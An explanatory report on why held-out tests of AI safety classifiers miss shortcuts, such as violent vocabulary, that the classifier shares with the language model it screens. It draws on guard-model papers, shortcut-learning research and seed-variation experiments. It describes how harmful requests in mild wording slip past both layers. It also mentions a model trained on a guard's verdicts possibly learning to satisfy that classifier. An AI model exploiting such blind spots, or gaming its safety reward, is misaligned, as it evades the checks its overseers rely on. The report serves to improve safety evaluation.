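# Why held-out tests miss shortcuts shared by a safety classifier and the model it screens

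## What does a held-out test measure when a safety classifier is built?

A safety classifier, or guard model, labels text as harmful or harmless. Companies that deploy a large language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) often run a safety classifier beside it to check what users type, what the model answers, or both, and to block anything labeled harmful. The language model being checked is the screened model. Its developers also train it to refuse harmful requests, and the classifier is there for the ones it fails to refuse.

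A safety classifier adds little if it fails on the same cases as the model it screens. For example, if both have learned to treat violent words as the mark of a harmful request, a harmful request in mild language passes both. Builders usually judge a classifier by a held-out test, which uses examples they kept out of training but took from the same source as the training data. A classifier can do very well on such a test and still share this weakness with the screened model, largely because the test examples come from that same source.

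### Training the two models

The Allen Institute for AI published both the data and the method behind its guard model, WildGuard. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a training set of 86,759 items, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response. Most of it is synthetic. The team generated harmful and harmless prompts across 13 categories of harm, then rewrote many of them as jailbreaks, which are prompts disguised to get past a model's refusal training. To get matching refusals and answers, they sent prompts to several language models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labelled each item for harm in the prompt, harm in the response, and refusal. When the team compared 500 of these labels with human judgments, the two agreed on 92% of items for prompt harm, 82% for response harm and 95% for refusal.

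The builder then fine-tunes an existing language model on the labelled items. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the correct label for each item becomes more probable.

Refusal training is separate from building the classifier and is often done by a different team, but the process is similar. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a mix of openly harmful requests, jailbreaks, and benign requests that only look harmful. A model with the developers' safety policy in its prompt wrote several candidate answers to each request. A second model removed the answers that complied with harmful requests or refused benign ones. The developers trained Beam on the remaining answers, with the policy removed from the prompt. Beam doesn't output a label, but like the classifier, it learns from examples to separate the requests it should decline from the rest.

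### Splitting the corpus

Before training, the builder sets part of the corpus aside for testing. The simplest way is to assign each example at random to the training set or the test set. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, merged nine public safety datasets into one benchmark of 32,460 conversations. They reserved two of the nine for a different kind of test and split the rest into 80% for training and 20% for testing. Sometimes researchers recombine an existing split before making their own. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) pooled the released training and test sets of BeaverTails, a public collection of question-answer pairs with safety labels, and drew new sets from the pool.

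Careful builders guard against leakage, where the same example or a near copy appears in both the training and test sets. The jailbreak study just mentioned did this for one dataset by keeping all conversations with the same goal on one side of the split. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), which draws on more than 55 public datasets, kept each dataset's original training and test split. With either precaution, the test examples still come from the same source as the training examples. A new prompt produced by the same generator from the same instructions is still the kind of prompt the classifier was trained on.

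To build WildGuard's test set, Rao and colleagues started with 1,725 prompt-response pairs split off from their synthetic data, and three human annotators labelled each pair afresh. The human labels are a real improvement on GPT-4's, but the prompts still came from the pipeline that produced the training prompts. Even a test set with a different name may be less independent than it seems. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that WildGuardMix (WildGuard's training and test data together) and the separate benchmark WildJailbreak both draw on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

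### Scoring the result

Take an invented test set of 1,000 prompts, 200 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful prompts | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless prompts | 20 | 780 | 800 |

Accuracy is the share of all prompts that the classifier labels correctly, here 940 of 1,000, or 94%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that it flags, 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, 160 of 180, or about 89%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or about 84%.

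Accuracy alone can make a poor classifier look good. A classifier that never flagged anything would have 80% accuracy on this set but zero recall. This is one reason guard builders prefer F1. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) uses F1 on the unsafe class as its main measure, and the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also compares guard models by F1.

F1 also has a weakness, because it depends on how common harmful prompts are in the test set. If the same classifier is tested on ten times as many harmless prompts, with the same rate of false alarms, precision drops to 44% and F1 to 57%, while accuracy rises to 97%. Precision on a deliberately balanced corpus is therefore a poor guide to precision in a service where nearly every request is harmless.

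All of these numbers depend on a threshold, the score above which the classifier flags a prompt. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ordering. *Trust The Typical* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.654 for the small version of Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, on WildGuardMix's test set. But the harmless examples in that evaluation came from other corpora, so a method could earn a high AUC partly by telling the corpora apart, without detecting harm any better.

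### What the score estimates

Let P be the source, a probability distribution over examples X with labels Y, and let f be the classifier. Its risk is R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average loss ℓ over P. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate. Nobody can compute it exactly, but the error rate on a random sample from P is an unbiased estimate of it, provided the builder has not used that sample to train or choose the classifier. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes the result as a kind of contract covering aggregate performance on future data from P.

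The margin of error on the estimate depends on how many examples count towards it. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall of 67.4% for WildGuard on the 282 harmful responses in WildGuard's own test set, which means the classifier caught 190 of them. The 95% margin for a sample of that size is about 5.5 percentage points either way. A larger test set would narrow the margin, but the estimate would still apply only to data drawn from the same distribution as the test set.

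A held-out test estimates a classifier's average performance on in-distribution data, meaning data from the same probability distribution as the training data. It doesn't measure performance on off-distribution data, such as next year's jailbreaks or text from a hospital's patients or users who write in another register. Because the score is an average, a classifier could fail on every instance of some rare kind of request and lose only a fraction of a point. The score also doesn't show which features of the text produced the verdicts.

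A held-out test of the classifier also doesn't measure how often the classifier and the screened model fail on the same prompts, which matters for any system with two layers. The invented classifier missed 40 harmful prompts. In a deployment where the screened model refuses all 40, no harm follows. In one where it answers all 40, each is a joint miss, a harmful case that the screened model does not refuse and the classifier does not flag. The table of counts is identical in both deployments, and so are accuracy, recall, F1 and AUC. Telling the deployments apart requires running both models on the same prompts and counting the failures they share.

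### Shortcuts and conflict cases

The intended property is what the builder wants the classifier to detect, here whether the content is harmful. A shortcut is some other feature that predicts the label in the training corpus. Violent vocabulary is the obvious candidate, since requests for help with violence often contain it and recipes seldom do.

A programmer might ask, "How to kill a Python process?", meaning how to end a running program written in the Python programming language. Rao and colleagues use this question to illustrate exaggerated caution in language models, and it illustrates the same problem in classifiers. A classifier that relies on violent words flags the question even though it is harmless. The question is a conflict case, an example on which the shortcut (violent words) and the intended property (harm) give different answers.

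The dangerous conflict cases are harmful requests that contain no alarming words. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "List methods to obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations." In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the request amounts to asking for help with misrepresentation. Blocking the Python question annoys a user, but a classifier that relies on alarming words lets the haircut request through, and a screened model that relies on the same words answers it.

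Builders know about the problem. WildGuard's training data include harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, and the Qwen team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones of similar form ("How to make a bomb", "How to make a cake"). These measures help with cues that builders anticipated. For other cues, a classifier that uses the shortcut scores almost the same as one that does not when the test corpus contains few conflict cases.

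### How the classifier and the model come to share a source

Models built by separate teams may share blind spots because their training data often have common sources, most directly when both teams reuse a public dataset. In one example from NVIDIA, *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and Sreedhar, 2025) released 34,248 labelled interactions between people and language models for training guard models. The dataset is also called Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2, according to a footnote in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025). *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) reports that NVIDIA fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter guard model on it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists the same dataset among the sources of the prompts used to teach a general-purpose language model to refuse. Anyone who uses that guard to screen that model therefore has two layers that share part of their safety training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026)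 reused over 4,000 of Nemotron 3 Nano's safety examples for another model.

Developers also build guards with data collected to train language models. BeaverTails was intended for aligning language models, or training them to be helpful and harmless, and *GSPR* (2025) uses it to train a guard. HH-RLHF, an older set of human preferences over chatbot answers, supplied prompts for WildGuard, ExpGuard and the IBM guard model in *Granite Guardian* (2024).

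Recent guard models also depend on other language models for much of their training data. Qwen3Guard (2025) starts from Qwen3, a general-purpose model already trained to follow instructions, and is trained on over 1.19 million human-annotated and synthetic samples. ExpGuard (2026) adds 19,907 specialist items on finance, medicine and law to 36,746 general ones from public sources, including Aegis 2.0. Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator (2026) combines human annotation and public datasets with synthetic jailbreaks and refusals.

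When language models write the responses, patterns in their output carry over into the corpus. Models with safety training tend to refuse harmful prompts, so builders often use them to write the harmless responses and use models without such training to write the harmful ones. Choi and colleagues had an older Mistral model write the compliant answers and a Gemma model write the refusals. Feng and colleagues counted the effect on labels in WildGuardMix, where all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labelled "unharmful". In that part of the corpus, a polite apology therefore perfectly predicts the "unharmful" label, although a real response can apologise and then give the dangerous instructions anyway.

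Labels from language models are a less visible link. GPT-4 labelled much of WildGuard's training data; for *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), Meta used human labels and labels from its own Llama 3.1 405B. The Qwen team combined votes from several Qwen models. If a labelling model relies on a surface cue, its mistakes are recorded as correct answers. If the same model also labels the test data, a classifier that copies those mistakes scores higher. Because of this risk, Choi and colleagues used three labelling models from different developers. That should help with quirks specific to one company's models, but less with habits that all three learned from similar data.

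Finally, developers can use a classifier directly in training the model it screens. The developers of Nemotron 3 Nano used a content-safety classifier to filter the responses the model learned from, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes the same step. The Qwen team used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. When only a "safe" verdict earned reward, the share of test prompts that Qwen3-4B refused in its non-thinking mode rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a second reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals, the share was 5.3%. WildGuard rated 98.1% of that version's responses safe, while a large Qwen model used as a judge rated 86.5% safe. The team kept Qwen3Guard out of the evaluation in case the model had learned to satisfy that particular classifier.

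None of this proves that a given pair of models relies on the same shortcut. Two models can train on the same dataset and learn different cues, particularly when one learns to label and the other to answer. Outsiders cannot even check how much training data many pairs share. Feng and colleagues, for example, list the training data distribution of both Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard as undisclosed.

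## Why can a held-out test not tell a shortcut from the intended property?

A builder cannot inspect another company's training data, but she can test her own classifier. However, a held-out test usually can't show whether the classifier has learned to detect harm or to rely on a shortcut such as violent vocabulary. Comparing two idealised classifiers explains why.

### Two classifiers on one test set

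Let C(x), the intended property, be 1 if the text x is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Let S(x) be 1 if x contains violent words and 0 if it doesn't. The intended classifier always outputs C(x), and the shortcut classifier always outputs S(x).

We assume for now that every label in the corpus is correct, so the intended classifier makes no errors. The shortcut classifier errs only on the conflict cases, where S(x) and C(x) differ. If these cases make up a share e of the corpus, the shortcut classifier's error rate is e, and the two error rates differ by e. Real classifiers fall between these two. One that followed the violent words in only half of the conflict cases would have an error rate of e/2.

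When e is zero, both classifiers give the same answer on every text the source can produce, so no test set from that source can separate them, however large it is. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A simple neural network did very well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes moved elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying by shape would have scored just as well on the original layout, and so would counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller than the stars. The data didn't favour any of these rules, so the network's design determined which one it learned. The paper notes that a convolutional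 network, a type common in image recognition, could not have taken this shortcut.

When e is small but not zero, the two classifiers differ on the corpus, but a test set may not reveal the difference. The chance that n random examples include no conflict case is (1 − e)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one, n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e), which is close to 3/e. That is about 300 examples if conflict cases are 1% of the corpus, about 3,000 if they are 0.1%, and about 30,000 if they are 0.01%. WildGuard's test set started from 1,725 pairs. At 0.1%, a sample of that size has an 18% chance of containing no conflict case. Even if a sample of 3,000 contains one, that case changes the error rate by only 0.03 percentage points, which is too little to notice.

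### Wrong labels and the missing comparison

Real labels contain mistakes, and these shrink the difference further. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η (the Greek letter eta), independently of the text. Some correct verdicts then count as errors, and some errors count as correct. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the general formula, which for two classes becomes

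measured error = (1 − 2η) × true error + η.

The intended classifier now has a measured error of η, and the shortcut classifier has η + (1 − 2η)e, so the gap between them has shrunk from e to (1 − 2η)e.

GPT-4's labels for prompt harm in WildGuard's data differed from human judgments on 8% of the items checked. If η is 8% and e stays at 0.1%, the measured error is 8% for a classifier that tracks the intended property and 8.084% for one that tracks the shortcut. With 3,000 test examples, the 95% margin on either number is about one percentage point. Reducing that margin to the size of the difference between them would take about 400,000 examples.

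Running both classifiers on the same examples would be far more efficient, since they disagree only on conflict cases. But the builder doesn't have the intended classifier; if she did, she would deploy it. She has only a single error rate of about 8%, which could come from bad labels, from hard examples or partly from a shortcut.

If the builder chooses among several candidates by their held-out scores, she can pick the wrong one. Suppose candidate A has learned the intended property imperfectly and errs on 1% of all texts. Candidate B errs on every conflict case but on only 0.8% of the rest, so its overall error on the held-out test is 0.9% and the builder picks it. If conflict cases make up 30% of the traffic after deployment, B's error rate rises to over 30%, while A's is still 1%.

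So far we have assumed that labelling mistakes are random, but a labelling model that relies on violent words would make mistakes that cluster on the conflict cases. Let q be the share of conflict cases on which the label follows the words rather than the harm. If all other labels are correct, the intended classifier has a measured error of qe and the shortcut classifier has (1 − q)e, so the shortcut classifier scores better once q passes one half. Toner and Storkey's theory guarantees that the better classifier keeps the better score, but only if mistakes are equally likely on all inputs and between all pairs of labels. In their experiments on standard image datasets, accuracy measured on noisy labels was a good guide to when to stop training, even with less regular noise. But they assume that the correct label remains the most probable one for every input, which is false when labels mostly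 follow the shortcut on conflict cases.

### From test error to deployment error

A difference of 0.1% would hardly matter if conflict cases stayed rare after deployment, but it can matter more as they become more common.

Let P be the distribution of the test data, as before, and Q the distribution of what the classifier meets in deployment, with densities p and q. (This q is a function, unrelated to the share of labels above.) The error in deployment is an average over Q, and reweighting each example turns it into an average over P:

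R_Q(f) = E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] = E_P[(q(X, Y) / p(X, Y)) × ℓ(f(X), Y)] ≤ w × R_P(f),

where w is the largest value of the ratio q/p. Deployment error is therefore at most the largest density ratio times the test error. The second equality requires that P can produce everything that Q can. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, prove a more general theorem about weighted votes of many classifiers. For a single classifier it reduces to this bound, plus a term for deployment cases that the source never produces. That extra term is at most the share of such cases.

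Suppose conflict cases make up 0.1% of the corpus and 30% of deployment traffic, and nothing else changes. The density ratio is 0.30/0.001 = 300 for conflict cases and 0.70/0.999, or about 0.7, for everything else. The shortcut classifier's test error of 0.1% can therefore rise to at most 300 × 0.1% = 30% in deployment, and it does reach 30% because the classifier gets every conflict case wrong.

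A classifier with the same test error could behave very differently:

| Classifier | Test error | Deployment error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Makes no errors | 0% | 0% |
| Errs only on conflict cases | 0.1% | 30% |
| Errs only on other cases | 0.1% | 0.07% |

The last two rows have the same held-out test score, although one classifier fails more than 400 times as often as the other in deployment. If the corpus contains no conflict cases, the density ratio for them is undefined and the extra term in the theorem applies instead. A shortcut classifier could then have a perfect test score and still be wrong on 30% of traffic.

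At the error rates of real guard models, the bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. A classifier with 94% accuracy has a test error of 6%, and 300 times 6% is 1,800%. Germain and colleagues' theorem also allows a milder measure of how far the distributions differ, the root mean square of the density ratio, which is about 9.5 here. The bound is then 9.5 times the square root of the test error, which is again 30% for the shortcut classifier but 233% for the one with 94% accuracy.

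The builder also doesn't know w. Germain and colleagues point out that she could estimate such ratios from unlabelled deployment data, provided the same text would get the same label in both places, but she has no such data before launch. After launch, people trying to get past the filter will look for requests it misses, which raises the share of conflict cases.

### More data from the same corpus

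With 10,000 test examples, the shortcut classifier's measured error would be 0.1%, give or take about 0.06 percentage points. A million examples would narrow that margin to about 0.006 percentage points, but the classifier's error in deployment would still be 30%.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows why collecting more data the same way doesn't remove a shortcut from the corpus. In its example, a collector draws film reviews from a balanced pool, in which a word such as "amazing" appears as often in negative reviews as in positive ones. When a negative review contains the word, the collector rejects it with probability r and draws another. Among the collected reviews that contain the word, the expected share of positive ones is 1/(2 − r), which is 50% with no rejection and about 91% with r = 0.9. This share doesn't depend on the number of reviews, so collecting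 more of them only brings the observed share closer to 91%. A test set from the same collector has the same expected share, so a model that relies on the word does well on it.

What more data does improve is the chance of noticing the correlation in the corpus. Gardner and colleagues compare the observed share p̂ of a label among n occurrences of a word with the share p₀ expected if the word carried no information:

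z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n).

If half the texts in a corpus are harmful, but 55% of those containing a certain word are, z is 1 after 100 occurrences of the word and 10 after 10,000. Chance could easily produce a z of 1, but not a z of 10. The team applied this test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Even with a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, a very large number of words correlated with the label. Many of the correlations were slight and involved ordinary words such as "for" and "to".

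A correlation in the corpus doesn't prove that a model uses it, so Gardner and colleagues also gave single words to a model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words most strongly associated with it with the 50 least associated. The model's average probability for the label was between 7.9 and 14.7 percentage points higher for the strongly associated words. The team acknowledges that single words are strange inputs for a model trained on sentences, and the model may treat the same words differently in context. Still, the result suggests that models learn weak cues as well as obvious ones. Geirhos and colleagues likewise conclude that making a dataset several orders of magnitude larger does not remove its shortcuts.

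### Structural conflict and underspecification

A held-out test can miss a shortcut because the shortcut raises the score or because it doesn't affect it. D'Amour and colleagues treat these as separate problems with different remedies.

They call it a structural failure, or structural conflict, when the shortcut raises the in-distribution score. One of their examples is a neural network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs. Doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous, and the network relied heavily on the ink. The doctors may have known things that the photograph doesn't show, so a network that uses the ink can beat any network that looks only at the skin. The ink would be missing in deployment, because the network would be helping to make the diagnosis.

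In the other case, underspecification, the input contains enough information to identify the correct label, but a shortcut also gives the correct label on nearly all of the training data. Many classifiers then score equally well, and training produces one of them for reasons unrelated to what the builder wants. Even the random seed used in training can determine which shortcut a model learns.

The two idealised classifiers fall under underspecification when e is close to zero. With correct labels, the intended classifier makes no errors, so the shortcut classifier can at best tie with it. A structural conflict needs something more, such as labels that mostly follow the shortcut or labels based on information that the text lacks. For example, a worried parent or a poisoner could ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. If the labellers could see each user's full history, and the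 malicious users in the corpus happened to type in lower case, then lower case would help to predict the label in a way that the content of the question could not.

In a structural conflict, a builder who picks the classifier with the highest score will tend to pick the shortcut, and she can avoid it only by accepting a lower score on this test. Under underspecification, the shortcut and the intended classifier score equally well, so her choice between them is arbitrary. She could switch to the intended classifier without lowering her score if she had some other way to recognise it. D'Amour and colleagues add that a structural conflict should produce the same defects in models trained the same way, whereas underspecification lets them differ. This difference is relevant to whether a safety classifier and the model it screens end up with the same shortcut, although the two usually learn different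 tasks.

Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, formally define underspecification. Among all the models a given architecture can represent, they consider the largest set whose members have low error on both the training data and the validation data (held-out data used for choosing between models) but make different predictions off-distribution. The larger that set is relative to the whole, the more underspecified the problem. The definition requires any two models in the set to disagree on nearly every off-distribution input, while the two classifiers in the example above disagree on only 30%. But the same conclusion holds for models that disagree less often. If they all pass the in-distribution test, it cannot be used to choose among them without further assumptions. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, and Teney and colleagues mention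 expert knowledge of the task, data from several different environments, and counterfactual examples as possible sources.

### Are all single-word cues shortcuts?

The argument so far depends on the assumption that someone can say which features are shortcuts. For language, Gardner and colleagues propose treating every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries any information about the label, so with two labels, p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every feature xᵢ. They argue that understanding language is a competency problem because a competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence and wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

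For a safety classifier, this standard would make any link between the word "bomb" and the label "harmful" a shortcut. To meet it, a corpus would need as many harmless texts as harmful ones containing "bomb", and the same balance for every other word.

Gardner and colleagues accept that relying on "amazing" is useful for classifying reviews accurately, and object to it only when the aim is to test understanding. They also mention correlations that are not artefacts of data collection. In modern English, for instance, a phrase beginning with "of" almost never attaches to the verb "have", and a program that analyses grammar should learn that.

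Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, raises a stronger objection using the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose that both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the review positive, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" makes it negative, but Gardner's definition treats the two words alike. Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect the label without correlating with it. In a simple artificial grammar where positive and negative adjectives, and phrases such as "was" and "wasn't", are perfectly balanced, no single word predicts the label, but changing any of these words can flip it. Such perfect balance would be extremely rare in real language, so the definition classes almost every word as spurious. Eisenstein concludes that only knowledge of the task can separate the correlations that threaten a classifier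 from those that don't.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) offers a more useful distinction, based on two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were replaced by something else that fits the context. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review is low on both, and a model should ignore it. The word "not" in a contradiction is high on necessity but low on sufficiency, so even a perfect reader needs it along with the rest of the sentence.

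Violent words in prompts are closer to "not" than to the director's name. Replacing "kill" with "greet" in "How do I kill my neighbour?" removes the harm, but "kill" is harmless in a question about a Python process. A classifier should therefore use the word along with its context. The apologies in WildGuard's refusals are more like the director's name, because adding "I'm sorry" to dangerous instructions doesn't make them safe. This distinction affects what a builder should do about a shortcut, because Joshi and colleagues found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance.

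Balancing single words would not be enough in any case. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a training set of four phrases: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Each word appears once with each label, so the set meets Gardner's standard. A model can still memorise the four pairs, and it will then call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing pairs of words as well would prevent this error, but in a set this small it would also leave nothing to learn. They add that some correlations are worth keeping, because readers need default assumptions when there is little context. A safety classifier that sees only a five-word prompt needs them too.

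The rule about single words therefore fails as a general claim. It rules out words that a good classifier needs, and it allows datasets that a model can solve by memorising word pairs. The narrower claim that almost no word determines the label in every context still holds.

### When a held-out test can reveal a shortcut

A held-out test can still reveal a shortcut if it contains enough conflict cases with correct labels. If conflict cases were 5% of the corpus, a test set of 1,725 examples would contain about 86 of them, and the shortcut classifier would get them all wrong.

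Even so, its accuracy would be 95%, which looks respectable. The builder has to score the conflict cases separately, but a handful is enough to tell the two classifiers apart. Of ten conflict cases with 8% of the labels wrong, the intended classifier would match about nine labels and the shortcut classifier about one. If conflict cases made up 0.1% of the data, she would need about 15,700 test examples for a 95% chance of getting ten. She would also have to pick them out, which is hard unless she already suspects that the shortcut is violent words.

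The conflict cases in a corpus may also be easier than those outside it. Joshi and colleagues tested this with a known shortcut in the sentence-pair task, assuming that the second sentence follows from the first if they share most of their words. "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although the words nearly match. They trained the language model RoBERTa-large on MNLI, a large collection of such pairs. On held-out MNLI pairs that shared most of their words but where the second sentence did not follow, the model got 93.6% right. On similar pairs from HANS, a test set designed to expose this shortcut, it got 56.2%. For BERT-base, an older and smaller model, the figures were 82.5% and 12.9%. Joshi and colleagues caution that part of the drop may be due to grammar that is rare in MNLI, not to the shortcut. But a builder who had looked only at the held-out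 conflict cases would have concluded that RoBERTa-large had almost no problem with overlapping words.

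## How differently can models with the same test score behave?

When a builder trains a safety classifier, a random number generator sets some parameters' starting values and the order of the training examples. The generator starts from a number called the random seed, which builders usually choose arbitrarily. Another seed would give a slightly different classifier with much the same held-out score, but the two classifiers can differ far more on off-distribution data.

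The main experiments on this date from 2019 to 2024 and used image classifiers and language models much smaller than today's.

### Retraining with a new seed

D'Amour and colleagues devised a protocol for finding these differences. They train the same model many times, changing only the seed or another arbitrary setting, and confirm that the copies have nearly equal held-out scores. They then give all the copies a stress test, an evaluation on inputs designed to show which features a model uses.

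If the copies' stress-test results vary, the team checks how large the spread is, usually by comparing it with the spread in held-out scores. They also check whether the held-out score predicts the stress-test result. If it does, the copies weren't equal to begin with. Finally, they check whether the copies differ systematically or each just makes a few random errors. The team considers the protocol conservative because a few dozen seeds give only a small sample of the models that training could produce.

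In one experiment, they trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. They then tested the copies on ImageNet-C, which contains the same held-out photographs with artificial damage. These are the results at the highest level of damage:

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across copies (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
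| Undamaged | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

The copies' accuracy varied about 24 times as much on pixelated photographs as on undamaged ones. The team found no clear correlation between a copy's held-out accuracy and its accuracy on any of the damaged sets, so picking the copy with the best held-out score would not have reliably found the one that handled damage best. A larger model with much more pretraining did better on average, but accuracy still varied across its 30 copies, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points on undamaged photographs and 1.9 points on those with changed contrast.

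The team used damaged photographs to test general robustness, but they also tested for a particular shortcut, gender stereotypes about occupations. They pretrained BERT-large, a bigger version of BERT-base, five times on the same text with different seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models did about equally well, with ratings that correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90.

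For the stress test, the team had each predictor rate how similar a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" is to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking". The difference between the two ratings measures how strongly the predictor associates the occupation with women. The team correlated these differences with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 for some predictors to 0.7 for others, and it was only weakly related to their held-out scores (rank correlation 0.21).

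The result was similar on a second task, working out which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, while the correlation with the occupational statistics ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Changing the seed therefore shifted the correlation about as much as changing the type of model had in earlier research, which found correlations from 0.31 to 0.55.

Predictors with the same pretraining seed tended to have similar correlations, especially on the pronoun task. Part of the tendency to use the shortcut therefore came from pretraining, before the model had seen any examples of the task. This could matter for guard models, since some start from a general-purpose language model, as Qwen3Guard does from Qwen3. A guard that shares its pretraining with the model it screens might also share some of its tendencies, although D'Amour and colleagues did not test this.

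They also analysed a simple neural network mathematically, with a more encouraging result for a two-layer system. Any two random versions of the network have practically the same in-distribution error. For either version, an adversary can find a small change to the inputs that roughly triples that version's error but leaves the other's almost unchanged. If safety classifiers and language models behaved like this, an attack tuned to one would often fail against the other. But the two networks in the analysis are assumed to differ only by chance, so the result doesn't cover a shortcut that both learned from the same data.

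### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found an even wider spread on the sentence-pair task from the previous section. They fine-tuned one pretrained model, the smaller BERT-base, 100 times on MNLI, varying only the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. Accuracy on the MNLI development set, which they kept out of training, ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%.

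They then tested the copies on HANS, including pairs that swap the subject and the object. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though the two sentences contain the same words, so a copy that relies on word overlap gets the pair wrong. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across the copies, where guessing would give 50%.

A builder could not have detected this variation from the development set. The copies had similar overall scores on it, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of its examples on average. Earlier experiments had found similar variation on artificial tasks, some with training sets designed to leave the right rule ambiguous. McCoy and colleagues found it after training on ordinary English sentences that nobody had selected to produce it.

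D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with their 100 copies of BERT-large and found that the pretraining seed also affected the results. Accuracy on MNLI's standard test ranged from 83.4% to 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was only 0.07. Accuracy on the standard test was more strongly correlated with how well a copy handled spelling mistakes, at about 0.4. Results on different stress tests were mostly weakly correlated with each other, so a builder who trains 20 classifiers and keeps the one least misled by violent vocabulary can't assume that it will also resist other shortcuts.

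A stress-test result for one trained model is therefore weak evidence about its architecture or training method. A company that retrains its guard model every few months needs to repeat the stress tests each time, even if the held-out score hasn't changed.

### Conflicting verdicts in content moderation

Toxicity classifiers, which websites use to filter abusive posts, are closely related to safety classifiers. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) studies predictive multiplicity, where models with similar average performance give conflicting labels to the same text.

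The team began with the most accurate of eight popular, publicly available toxicity classifiers. They fine-tuned its base model 40 times on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly implicit toxic speech, changing only the seed. They discarded five copies that performed too far below the public version and compared how the other 35 classified texts from four datasets. At least two copies disagreed on 34.2% of the texts, and on 28.6% of ToxiGen's own test set. The team then did the same with a second classifier, keeping 16 of 20 copies, and found disagreements on 23.9% of texts.

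These percentages depend partly on the number of copies. A text counts if even one of the 35 copies disagrees with the others, so adding copies can only raise the total. The rate at which two copies disagree, which doesn't have this problem, averaged 8.3% for the first classifier and 6.9% for the second. If a company had deployed one copy of the first classifier, training it with another seed would therefore have reversed the result on about one text in twelve.

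The copies disagreed more often on texts that had divided human annotators, but they sometimes disagreed when the annotators had been unanimous. Conflicts were also more common on some subjects than others. With the first classifier, about 35% of texts attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting verdicts, compared with about 30% of texts attacking women or men. A held-out score can't show any of this, because a copy's error in passing one text can be offset by correctly flagging another.

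However, these conflicts don't prove that the copies relied on different shortcuts. Two copies disagreed on 6.8% of ToxiGen's own test set, only slightly less than the 8.3% across all four datasets. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the large differences appeared only on sentences unlike most of the training data. If one copy puts the probability of toxicity at 51% and another puts it at 49%, they will give opposite verdicts even if they use the same features. Gomez and colleagues did not run a stress test that could separate such borderline cases from differences in what the copies had learned.

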